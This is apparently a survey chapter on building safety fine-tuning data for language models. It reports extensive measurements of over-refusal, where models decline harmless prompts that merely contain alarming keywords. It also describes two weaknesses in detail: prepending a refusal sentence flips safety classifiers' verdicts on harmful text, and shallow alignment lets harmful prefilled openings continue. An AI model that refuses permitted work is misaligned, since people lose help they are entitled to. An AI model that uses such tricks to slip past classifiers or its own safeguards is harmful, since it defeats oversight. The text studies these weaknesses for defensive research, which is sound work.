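Each harmful prompt in the dataset needs a target response. Training raises the probability of every token in that response, so the model learns its wording, length and tone along with the decision not to help. Developers get these responses from people, fixed templates, a stronger model, or the model they are training.

### Human writers and templates

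People wrote many of the safe responses for early chat models. According to its 2023 report on Llama 2, Meta instructed writers to address any immediate safety concern first, then explain the risks of the request, then add further information if possible. Such a response is close to an educational refusal. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta still relied mainly on human-written safety data but found errors and inconsistencies in it, particularly where the policy was subtle. It built AI tools to help with quality control and used a model, with human editors, to revise older refusals to match new tone guidelines.

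Having people write the responses is slow, but it makes the most sense for partial answers, where someone has to decide how much is safe to tell. Two writers may decide differently, which puts contradictory examples in the training data.

Producing safe responses from templates takes almost no work. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used eight templates to respond to harmful prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, and chose the template for each prompt by its ID. All eight start by declining, and six add a general reason, such as that the request could cause harm. Five point the user to professionals, support services or official safety resources, and the other three offer help with a different topic.

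The choice of template doesn't depend on what the prompt asks. The house-breaking prompt could receive the one that suggests contacting local emergency services, which would suit a question about self-harm but not one about burglary. This did not matter much for Bao and colleagues, who were studying whether harmful fine-tuning can be detected from the changes in a model's weights. They needed pairs of training sets with the same prompts in the same order, differing only in whether the responses complied or refused, and templates are well suited to that kind of controlled comparison.

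Kang and colleagues used twenty refusal templates in their experiments on selecting jailbreak prompts, picking one at random for each harmful prompt so that the model would not overfit to a single pattern. The templates are all direct refusals of 5 to 23 words, with no explanation of what is harmful about the request and no suggested alternative.

All eight templates in the first set and 17 of the twenty in the second begin with "I", so the first token is nearly always the same. The only useful thing a model can learn from the prompt is whether to refuse, because the prompt contains no clue about which of the twenty templates will follow. On prompts it hasn't memorized, the model can do no better than give each template a probability of 1/20, so its average loss per response can't go below $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$.

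### Responses from a stronger model

A stronger model can tailor each response to its prompt, as GPT-3.5-turbo did for Bianchi and colleagues. Some newer pipelines use several models. *Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026), which covers models that read images as well as text, sends each safety prompt and a constitution (a written set of principles) to frontier models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1. A judge model compares their responses in pairs and selects those that are both safer and more effective. The model being trained then rewrites the selected responses in its own style, and resampling brings the rewrites close in length to its usual responses.

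The last two steps deal with a side effect of borrowing responses from another model. If one model writes the safe responses and another writes the ordinary ones, the two groups differ in style as well as content, and the trained model may learn to change its style whenever it refuses. It can also learn the first model's mistakes about what to refuse.

### Responses from the model itself, with a policy in the prompt

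A model that has learned to follow instructions can write its own safe responses if the prompt includes a safety policy. The developer then trains the model to give the same responses without the policy. Meta did this for Llama 2 with a short instruction to respond safely. The company kept a new response only if a reward model scored it above the model's original response.

*PolicyAlign* (2026) describes the two roles formally. The teacher, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, C)$, receives the prompt $x$ and the policy $C$, while the student, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, receives only the prompt. Ordinary SFT on the teacher's responses then amounts to

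$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, C)} \big[ -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \big]$$

The policy $C$ affects which responses enter the dataset but is not included in the student's input. With enough data and a flexible enough student, the training loss is lowest when $\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x, C)$, meaning that the student responds without the policy exactly as the teacher does with it.

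*PolicyAlign* uses a different loss, which trains the student on its own responses, but its method of choosing prompts would also work for SFT. The method ranks prompts by how much the policy changes the response. If a model refuses the house-breaking prompt whether or not it is given the policy, training on that refusal teaches it little.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a full pipeline of this kind, in which the responses include reasoning traces. The pipeline follows deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about safety principles before it answers.

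1. A model receives the safety policy in its system prompt (the developer's instructions, which come before the user's message) along with a request, and generates several candidates.
2. A judge model discards candidates that comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones.
3. A second model rewrites the reasoning so that it reads as general thinking about safety and not as a recital of the policy.
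4. The developers remove the policy and train on what remains.

The rewriting in step 3 keeps the model from learning to cite a policy that it can't see during training. Safety examples, including harmless look-alikes, make up 1.6% of the dataset for this stage, a smaller share than in the Olmo 3 recipes.

The wording of the policy largely determines the type of response. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) includes two very different safety prompts. One only requires the assistant to be safe and not to answer questions that violate the law or its own policies. The other lists 21 kinds of prohibited content and requires brief, polite refusals. A model following the second would write mostly direct refusals, even when it could write a good partial answer.

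Generating responses this way keeps the model's usual style and needs no larger model. *ThinkSafe* (2026) applies it to reasoning models by having a frozen copy of the model write the responses, with an added instruction that encourages safety reasoning. However, a policy can't give the model abilities it lacks. If the model can't tell a general description of burglary from one a burglar could use, its partial answers will be unreliable however carefully the developer writes the policy.

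### One prompt, six training records

Suppose a developer wants one record of each type for the prompt "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". For each type, the table gives an invented instruction to the writer (a person or a model), the response that goes into the record, and the check the response has to pass.

| Type | Instruction to the writer | Target response | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
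| Direct refusal | None. Pick a template at random. | I must decline that request. | The prompt really is harmful. |
| Explained refusal | Decline in one sentence, then give at least two sentences on why the request is harmful. | I can't help with breaking into a house. Burglary is a serious crime. Anyone who comes home during a break-in could be badly hurt. | The reason fits this prompt. |
| Educational refusal | Decline, teach the user something about the harm, and suggest a better course. | I can't help with breaking into a house. People can feel unsafe at home long after a burglary, even if they lost nothing valuable. If you're worried about your own locks, a locksmith can inspect them. | The lesson is accurate and the suggestion is lawful. |
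| Rationale-only response | Delete the refusal statement from the explained refusal. Change nothing else unless the grammar requires it. | Burglary is a serious crime. Anyone who comes home during a break-in could be badly hurt. | No sentence declines, and no guide follows. |
| Redirection | Decline, then offer help with a lawful need that might lie behind the request. | I can't help with that. If you've lost your keys, I can help you write to your landlord about a spare set. | The alternative supplies no part of the guide. |
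| Partial answer | Give only what a home-security leaflet would contain. Leave out tools and methods. | Burglars look for easy ways in, such as an unlocked door or a window hidden from the street. Locking up and trimming hedges make a house a harder target. | Nothing explains how to get past a lock. |

If a candidate for the partial answer named a tool for forcing a window, it would fail the check, and the writer would have to try again. The finished record contains only the prompt and the target response, not the instruction, any policy or the rejected candidates.

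The rationale-only response is an edited copy of the explained refusal, as in Kim and Kim's comparison. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to put 256 existing responses into a standard form, with one short refusal followed by at least two sentences of reasons. The model then deleted or moved parts, keeping the rest of the wording where possible. If it had written each version from scratch, the reasons and tone could have differed too, and the comparison would not have isolated the effect of the refusal statement.

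### Human review, judges and rejection sampling

Human reviewers can apply any of these checks, but reading every response is practical only for small datasets. Larger projects use a judge model and have people label a sample to see how well it agrees with them. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. When Kim and Kim compared their judge with people on responses to harmless look-alikes, kappa was 0.81. If chance alone would produce agreement half the time, this corresponds to agreement on about 90% of responses.

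In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) tried to use OpenAI's o1 as a judge to classify refusals, but it often refused.

Rejection sampling uses the judge to choose among several candidates. If each candidate independently has a probability $q$ of passing, the probability that at least one of $k$ candidates passes is $1-(1-q)^k$. With $q = 0.4$ and four candidates, this is 87%. The other 13% of prompts get no response and drop out of the dataset. In practice $q$ varies from prompt to prompt, so the dropped prompts tend to be those the writer handles worst, which are often the ones most worth including.

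A good filter also has to remove false refusals. *STAR-S* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety rules, keeps only refusals of harmful prompts and answers to harmless ones. The model trained on these responses writes the candidates for the next round, and each round of training starts from the original model. *ThinkSafe* filters responses to both harmful and harmless prompts with Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier, and keeps those labeled safe. This filter cannot remove false refusals, because refusing a harmless prompt is safe.

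### Safety classifiers and refusal phrases

Many safety classifiers treat a refusal phrase as evidence that the whole response is safe. This is a problem for developers who use these classifiers to filter their data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a likely cause in the classifiers' training data. They counted the labels on responses to harmful prompts in the WildGuardMix and GR-Train datasets.

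| Response | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled harmless | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| No refusal, labelled harmless | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| No refusal, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

Refusals appear mostly among the safe responses in these datasets because developers often get those responses from aligned models, which tend to refuse, and the harmful ones from unaligned models, which don't. WildGuardMix contains no response that apologizes, declines and then gives a burglary guide anyway. A classifier trained on it can therefore lower its loss by learning to treat "I cannot" as a sign that a response is harmless.

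To test for this shortcut, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuardMix's test set and added a sentence to the start of each. They tried three refusals, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", and three control sentences, such as "The capital of France is Paris." For each set of three, the table shows the share of all 282 responses for which at least one sentence changed the classifier's label from harmful to harmless.

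| Classifier | Refusal sentences | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 16.0% | 5.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.9% | 3.6% |

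The first row understates WildGuard's weakness. WildGuard recognized only 67.4% of the harmful responses, so a refusal sentence could reverse its verdict on more than half of those it had caught. More complete refusals had a stronger effect. "I cannot" alone flipped 4.6% of the labels, the full sentence flipped 21.4%, and a version with an apology flipped 37.7%. The words "fulfill your request" alone flipped none.

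WildGuard and GuardReasoner, whose training data is in the audit, were among the classifiers most affected by refusal phrases. The two Nemotron classifiers, which were barely affected, were trained on Aegis2 or data derived from it. Aegis2's developers had added 5,200 safe responses written by Gemma-2-27B, including explanations of harm and redirections as well as direct refusals. This pattern fits the training-data explanation but doesn't prove it, because the classifiers also differ in other ways. Nobody has yet trained the same classifier on balanced and unbalanced data and compared the results.

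The effect on Llama-Guard-3-8B, the classifier in the *ThinkSafe* pipeline, was small when the phrase came at the start of the response and larger when it came at the end, reaching 23.9% on Aegis2's test set. Even with no phrase added, the classifier missed about half of the harmful responses in that set, so refusal phrases are not its only weakness as a filter.

The effect on a filtered dataset depends on how often the writer mixes refusals with harmful content. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 candidates apologize, decline and then give harmful instructions anyway. At its normal detection rate, WildGuard would miss about 7 of them. If they all began with the most effective refusal sentence, it would miss about 14. Such responses seem to be rare in ordinary data, since GR-Train contains only 114. They are probably more common when the writer is told to decline and then offer something useful, as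 it is for redirections.

The shortcut may also lead a classifier to label good responses as harmful when they contain no refusal. Among the WildGuardMix responses that don't refuse a harmful prompt, 78% are harmful, so a classifier could learn to treat a missing refusal phrase as a sign of harm. The flip tests don't measure this. If it happens, filtering would discard rationale-only responses and partial answers more often than refusals, and the finished dataset would contain a larger share of refusal statements than the writer produced.

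Developers could reduce the first problem by removing the refusal statement before running the classifier. Feng and colleagues instead switched off a small set of internal components associated with the shortcut. Across seven classifiers, the average flip rate for phrases at the start fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and average accuracy on unmodified responses changed little.

### Refusals already in the ordinary data

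The general instruction data that developers mix with their safety examples also contains refusals, many of them unrelated to safety. In 2024, von Recum and colleagues conducted a large audit of refusals in public instruction and preference datasets. Their taxonomy has 16 categories in two main groups. "Should not" refusals involve illegality, privacy, dangerous information and similar concerns. "Cannot" refusals occur when the model lacks the skill, information or means to do a task, such as generating an image.

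The researchers began with a small set of refusals found by hand and with a language model. They converted every response in the datasets to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searched for responses close to the average of the known refusals. A language model verified the best matches, and the researchers added these to the set for the next search. GPT-4o proposed categories for each refusal, and one of eight human annotators corrected them.

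This produced 8,650 labelled refusals. More than half came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another 1,315 came from OpenOrca, 884 from a set of shared ChatGPT conversations and 120 from Alpaca. At that rate, 20,000 Alpaca examples in a mixture like Bianchi and colleagues' would include about 46 refusals, nearly half as many as the 100 safety examples in their smallest safety set. The search wasn't exhaustive, so these counts are better read as minimums than as estimates of how common refusals are.

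The audit found no refusals of prompts about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and few jailbreaks. A developer who relied on refusals already in public data would therefore have had almost no examples for some of the most serious harms.

The annotators often couldn't tell why a model had refused. Four of them independently labelled 501 of the refusals, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. The sample was deliberately weighted towards unusual examples, so agreement on typical refusals would probably be higher. But von Recum and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the responses, many of which included no reason, so the annotators had to guess it from the prompt.

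Automated labelling was no more reliable. A small classifier built on embeddings matched the annotators' majority label 52.5% of the time, about the same as the best large language model tested. Its estimated cost was half a cent per 1,000 refusals, compared with about $10 for GPT-4o at 2024 prices. At that price, it could sort all the refusals in an instruction dataset before training, but about half of its labels would differ from the majority's on hard cases like these.

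## What short refusals teach a model

A dataset of direct refusals pairs hundreds of different prompts with nearly the same response. A model can predict that response from very little information about the prompt, so it can fit the dataset without learning what makes a request harmful.

### The first token accounts for most of the loss

Suppose every refusal opens with the same eight tokens. After a harmful prompt, the model gives the first of them a probability of 0.2. Once the opening has begun, it gives each of the other seven a probability of 0.99. The loss on the opening is

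$$-\ln 0.2 - 7\ln 0.99 \approx 1.61 + 0.07 = 1.68$$

About 96% of this loss comes from the first token. Raising its probability to 0.99 would reduce the total to 0.08, while predicting the other seven perfectly would remove only 0.07. The first token also has the most influence on the weight updates. For a target token with probability $p$, the loss pushes up the model's score for that token with a strength of $1-p$, which is 0.8 for the first token and 0.01 for each of the others.

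Real models are less certain about the later tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) measured the probabilities that two Llama base models gave to each token of 256 refusals. The probabilities rose sharply after the first few positions and levelled off at around 0.5, partly because the rest of a refusal can be worded in many ways. At 0.5, each later token still adds 0.69 to the loss, so most of the loss in a long refusal with varied wording comes after the opening, while the 96% figure applies to short, fixed phrases.

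### A keyword can be enough to predict a refusal

Because the ordinary prompts in the dataset need other openings, training has to find something in the prompt that predicts which opening comes next.

Suppose 50 of the harmful prompts contain the word "kill" and none of the ordinary ones do. A model that learns to refuse any prompt containing "kill" can lower the first-token loss on each of the 50 from 1.61 to 0.01. A model that learns to refuse based on whether someone would get hurt can reach the same loss, but no lower. The next seven tokens are identical for every harmful prompt, so neither model has an advantage on them.

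The keyword rule raises the loss only when an ordinary prompt contains the keyword. If the model gives the refusal opening a probability of 0.99 after a question about killing weeds, the correct opening gets at most 0.01, for a loss of at least 4.6. The rule lowers the total loss on the harmful prompts by about 80, so about 17 such questions would cancel the benefit. The rule is also easy to learn, because the model's activations already identify the words and topic of a prompt, and training only has to connect them to the refusal opening. The activations may identify harm as well, but training on this dataset does not favor that signal.

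Kim and Kim tested whether a fixed opening causes false refusals even when it has nothing to do with refusing. They added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of each rationale-only response. Llama-3.1-8B then answered 44% of XSTest's harmless look-alikes, down from 71% and close to the 39% it answered with a standard refusal statement. With 15 different wordings of the refusal statement, it answered 55%. Repetition therefore seems to cause much of the drop, as the token-level account predicts, and varying the wording reverses only part of it.

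They also tested keywords directly. Their 256 harmful training prompts each contained one of five words. In each version of the dataset, they added a refusal statement only to the roughly 51 responses to prompts containing one of the words, and left the rest as rationales. The table shows the share of 50 harmless prompts for each keyword that the resulting models answered.

| Keyword in the harmless prompts | No refusal statements in training | Statements for the same keyword | Statements for a different keyword |
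|---|---|---|---|
| drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

For every keyword, the model trained to refuse prompts with that word answered the fewest harmless prompts containing it. Some of the differences amount to only a few prompts, since each prompt counts for two percentage points. Attaching refusal statements to any of the other words also lowered the response rate for "money" almost as far, so that result is less specific to its keyword. Still, the pattern is hard to explain unless the model associates the refusal opening with particular words or their topics.

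Replacing a word with a synonym helps to separate the word's effect on refusals from the topic's. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, did this with harmless prompts that eight instruction-tuned models had refused. Replacing one influential word with a milder synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model, while replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points. In *EVOREFUSE* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused a harmless request containing "dangerous" and "explode" but answered once neutral words replaced them. These models had been through their developers' full training, so the results show that the models are sensitive to certain words but not which training stage made them so.

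Models don't rely on keywords alone. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), a small Qwen model refused every harmful prompt even after the researchers removed the alarming words. Keywords still had an effect, as the model refused 59% of harmless prompts that contained such words and 8% of those that didn't. False refusals are also less common in the newest models. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current frontier models get nearly perfect scores on the classic false-refusal tests. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, Claude Opus 5 wrote refusals to only 6.2% of the prompts, though a separate classifier blocked another 17.4%.

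### Safety training that mainly changes the first few tokens

If most of the useful training signal is at the start of a refusal, safety training may leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found this in the Llama 2 and Gemma chat models.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" reports that, on the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI test set, Llama-2-7B-Chat started with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and Gemma-7B's chat version started with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The paper also tested the corresponding base models, with and without a refusal opening for them to continue. Without one, the Llama base model produced harmful responses to 68.6% of the instructions. With one, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending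 on the wording. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Because a base model already tends to continue a refusal once it has started, training can prevent most harmful responses by making a refusal opening more likely.

To see whether training had taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the chat and base models at each position $t$ of a harmful answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, using

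$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{chat}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

The two models' predictions differed much more over the first few tokens than over later ones. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Training can bring this product close to zero by lowering only the probability of the first token. The probability of the rest can stay high, so a response that doesn't open with a refusal may continue as if the model had received little safety training. Ordinary safety data doesn't correct this, because people don't write responses that start to help with a crime and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rarely corrects it either, because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal seldom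 generates a harmful opening that training could penalize.

Qi and colleagues therefore wrote the missing examples themselves. A recovery example places the first $k$ tokens of a harmful answer $h$ after the prompt and trains the model to continue with a refusal $r$:

$$\ell_{\text{recovery}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100, and the resulting text is incoherent because it switches from instructions to a refusal mid-answer. The loss covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part.

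They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, along with Alpaca instructions paired with the model's own answers. When the first 5 to 40 tokens of a response were already harmful, the original model went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases, compared with 3% to 5% for the retrained model. The retrained model's predictions at later positions also differed more from the base model's than the original model's did. Its AlpacaEval win rate fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

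*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence was about 1.8 at the start of a response and 0.5 later. The paper attributes the difference to early tokens affecting every later prediction, which gives the weights behind them a stronger training signal. Lyu and colleagues offer a compatible explanation that is closer to the eight-token example. They prove that when a base model is nearly certain of the later tokens of a refusal, those tokens contribute almost nothing to the weight updates.

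Recovery training helps less as the harmful start gets longer. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) used harmful starts of 500 tokens to test a version of Gemma-2-9B that had received this training. It refused to continue in 47% to 61% of cases across four test sets, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. Its false refusals on XSTest fell slightly, from 14.0% to 12.8%, so it had not become more cautious in general.

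Models can also learn to recover from both unsafe and overcautious reasoning. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on reasoning traces that began unsafely for harmful prompts and overcautiously for harmless ones. The model had to correct the bad start to earn a high reward. Compared with the same kind of training without flawed starts, this raised average safety on direct harmful requests by 12.3% and helpfulness on a test of false refusals by 7.8%.

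Other changes to training also affect later parts of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) presents preference data in stages, and the resulting models suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as models trained with standard DPO. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model writes an assessment before it decides whether to help, and the effect of training spreads across the assessment and peaks near the decision. Shallow alignment therefore seems to result from the training data and response format, which developers can change.

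### Refusal triggers

Recovery examples change what happens after a response begins, but they don't teach the model which features of a prompt should lead to a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., March 2026) studies the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, a request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains the phrase "can you help me" and the idea of making a video. Because the refusal follows the whole prompt, the model may associate all of it with refusing.

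They call these harmless remnants refusal triggers, and extracted them in three steps:

1. GPT-4o listed the harmless events in a harmful prompt.
2. It rewrote the prompt to remove the harm while keeping those events and as much of the wording as possible.
3. The researchers sent the result back to GPT-4o. If it didn't answer, they repeated the extraction.

A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a filing cabinet legally and securely. GPT-4o also rewrote each trigger at three levels of distance from the original. The first level kept all the trigger's content in different words, the second could drop one element, and the third could drop several.

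The main model was a version of Llama-3-8B whose refusals someone else had already removed. Before safety SFT, it refused 4% of the triggers. After SFT on a mix of harmful and benign data, it refused 71% of the triggers, 71% of the close paraphrases, 64% of the second-level versions and 45% of the most distant ones. After SFT on harmful prompts alone, it refused at least 96% at every level, but it was refusing almost everything, so this result is little evidence of how similarity affects refusals.

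A second model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, showed a similar decline in refusals with distance from the training data after a variant of SFT that puts a short cooperative phrase before each refusal. However, before this training, the model already refused 22% of the triggers and only 3% of the distant rewrites. So part of the decline probably reflects how alarming the prompts sound.

Xue and colleagues then looked for the same effect in ordinary prompts. They took prompts from Koala, a collection of dialogue data, and compared the retrained Llama 2 model's activations on each prompt with its activations on the triggers. They measured cosine similarity, which is high when two sets of activations point in the same direction, and averaged it over the layers from the fifteenth onward. For each prompt, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. Prompts the model refused were closer to their nearest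 triggers than prompts it answered. This is a correlation, but it suggests that triggers affect how the model responds to prompts that nobody derived from the training data.

The proposed remedy is to put the triggers back into the dataset with helpful answers. The table compares using 248 of these matched examples with using about 22,000 Alpaca examples as the benign part of the Llama 3 model's SFT data.

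| Test | Before SFT | With Alpaca | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *False refusal* | | | |
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless | 10.0% | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| GSM8K | 0.0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| SQL-1K | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| OR-Bench, hard | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| *Harmful compliance* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful | 80.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
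| HEx-PHI | 84.6% | 0.0% | 2.1% |

The matched examples led to far fewer false refusals than Alpaca did, with somewhat more harmful compliance. Results were similar for a Qwen2.5 model and for reinforcement learning. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings false refusals below the starting level, but every false refusal rate in their table of SFT results is higher than before SFT. On OR-Bench's hard prompts, the model still refused more than half.

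The Alpaca results are suspiciously bad. The model refuses 96% of school mathematics problems, so it has learned to refuse nearly everything, which doesn't normally happen with this much general data. Kim and Kim trained Llama-3.1-8B on 256 direct refusals and only 1,024 Alpaca examples, and their model still solved 56% of GSM8K with worked examples in the prompt. A better-tuned Alpaca run might have closed much of the gap.

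Comparing the benign examples with each other gives more convincing evidence. When Xue and colleagues replaced the original triggers with the second-level rewrites, false refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55%, and with the third-level ones to 60%. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. The closest counterexamples therefore prevented the most false refusals, though the model also complied with more harmful requests. The need for close counterexamples may also explain why Lu and colleagues gained so little from adding XSTest prompts to their SFT data, since those prompts came from a separate test set and did not correspond to particular harmful prompts in the training data.

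All these rates come from searching responses for refusal phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method misses unusually worded refusals and counts responses that apologize and then help as refusals. These errors alone are unlikely to explain the large differences in the table, because the models were trained on standard refusals and would tend to use detectable phrases. The smaller differences in harmful compliance are less certain.

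### The case for direct refusals

Despite these problems, direct refusals have practical advantages. They are easy to write and check because they follow a template and contain no explanation or partial answer that could be wrong. A one-sentence refusal also gives no details about the subject, which is valuable when even experts disagree about which details are dangerous.

Direct refusals also work well on openly malicious prompts. After training on 256 of them, Kim and Kim's Llama model answered 3% of the harmful prompts in AdvBench and 2% of those in MaliciousInstruct, another standard set. Their Mistral model answered 5% and 1%. On the harder requests in HarmBench, the two models answered 31% and 32%, so training that works on blunt requests may not work as well on others. A developer who uses direct refusals has more reason to include harmless prompts that closely match the harmful ones,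 since the responses don't indicate how the two differ.

Brevity can also be a deliberate choice of tone. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes an OpenAI guideline that refusals should usually be one sentence, with a brief apology and statement of inability, and should never be preachy. The guideline makes exceptions for some risky situations. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, still lists refusal alongside safe completion as a response to certain categories of instruction (OpenAI, 2025).

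Current models mostly say plainly that they won't help. Li and colleagues found that 90% of the refusals in their sample were explicit, and that none of the 16 models softened them with hedges. Most of those refusals also gave a reason, so direct refusals, which give none, were much less common than explicit ones.

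## What an explanation adds to a refusal

Kim and Kim found that explained refusals caused more false refusals than direct ones on XSTest for three of their four main models. One might expect the opposite, because a rationale should give a model more to learn from than a direct refusal does. The reason varies with the prompt ("burglary is a crime" for one, "counterfeiting is a crime" for another), so the model has to use the content of the prompt to predict it.

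### The same requests with different responses

Kim and Kim fine-tuned four base models on 256 harmful prompts from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset and 1,024 Alpaca examples. They chose base models so that earlier safety training wouldn't affect the comparison. Every run used the same prompts, Alpaca examples and training settings, so the runs differed mainly in how the safe responses were put together.

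The table shows the share of XSTest's harmless look-alikes that each model answered.

| Safe responses in training | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | 48% | 56% | 50% | 31% |
| Explained refusal, statement first | 39% | 49% | 44% | 37% |
| Explained refusal, statement in the middle | 58% | 57% | 56% | 61% |
| Explained refusal, statement last | 60% | 60% | 54% | 61% |
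| Explained refusal, 15 different opening statements | 55% | 63% | 44% | 43% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then rationale | 44% | 55% | 51% | 54% |
| Rationale only | 71% | 75% | 68% | 65% |
| Rationale only, first sentence | 74% | 70% | 69% | 69% |
| Rationale only, generic | 66% | 69% | 60% | 60% |
| Rationale only, request-specific | 80% | 83% | 72% | 72% |

A generic rationale refers to the requested act with a phrase like "this kind of behavior", while a request-specific rationale names it. For a prompt about making counterfeit money, the generic rationale is that engaging in this kind of behavior is illegal, and the request-specific rationale is that counterfeiting money is illegal. The ordinary rationales include both kinds, and their results fall between those of the generic and request-specific rationales for all four models.

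Adding a rationale after a fixed opening lowered Llama's rate from 48% to 39%. Removing the opening and keeping the rationale raised it to 71%, and naming the requested act raised it to 80%. On OKTest, a second set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the four models answered 41% to 55% of prompts after training on explained refusals and 60% to 77% after training on rationales alone.

The order in which a model writes helps to explain this. For a refusal statement $s$ followed by a rationale $r$, the loss on a prompt $x$ splits into two parts:

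$$\ell(s, r \mid x) = \ell(s \mid x) + \ell(r \mid x, s)$$

The first part of the loss is the same as for a direct refusal, so the model can still lower it by relying on a keyword in the request. The rationale adds only the second part, which concerns what to write once the refusal has started. Without the refusal statement, the loss is $\ell(r \mid x)$, and the first words of the response already depend on the request. For example, "Counterfeiting" is a likely first word only if the prompt is about counterfeiting.

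But the two parts share the same weights, so learning to write rationales could still improve the decision to refuse, and with more safety data it seems to. Kim and Kim repeated the experiment with up to 2,048 safety examples. At that size, Llama answered 16% of the XSTest prompts after training on direct refusals and 35% after training on explained ones, and Qwen answered 20% and 34%. For Mistral and Gemma, the difference was only two points. Explained refusals also did better than direct ones in three of four additional models, which ranged from 2 to 72 billion parameters. So adding a rationale after the opening didn't help in the main experiment, but it can help in other cases. Rationale-only responses gave the highest answer rate at every model size and every dataset size.

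### Position, wording and length

Moving the refusal statement to the end of the response, without removing any sentences, raised the rate of answers on XSTest by 10 to 24 points, so the statement's content is probably not the only problem. Putting the statement last still did worse than omitting it, perhaps because a model that learned to end with a refusal sometimes adds one after a cautious answer to a harmless prompt.

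The neutral prefix "Thank you for asking!" also lowered answer rates for all four models, even though it doesn't decline anything. In one of Kim and Kim's examples, a user asks how to fix a cracked pipe. The model trained with the prefix thanks the user, warns that working with pipes can be dangerous, and recommends a plumber, while the rationale-only model explains how to apply epoxy putty. The model trained with the prefix seems to have learned that the prefix introduces a warning, and it uses the prefix too widely.

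Varying the refusal statement helps less reliably than the Llama result alone suggests. The fifteen hand-written versions, which range from formal to sympathetic, raised the XSTest answer rate by 16 points for Llama, 14 for Mistral and 6 for Qwen, but made no difference for Gemma. They also made some models less safe. Mistral's compliance with AdvBench's harmful prompts rose from 1% to 10%, and Gemma's from 1% to 6%.

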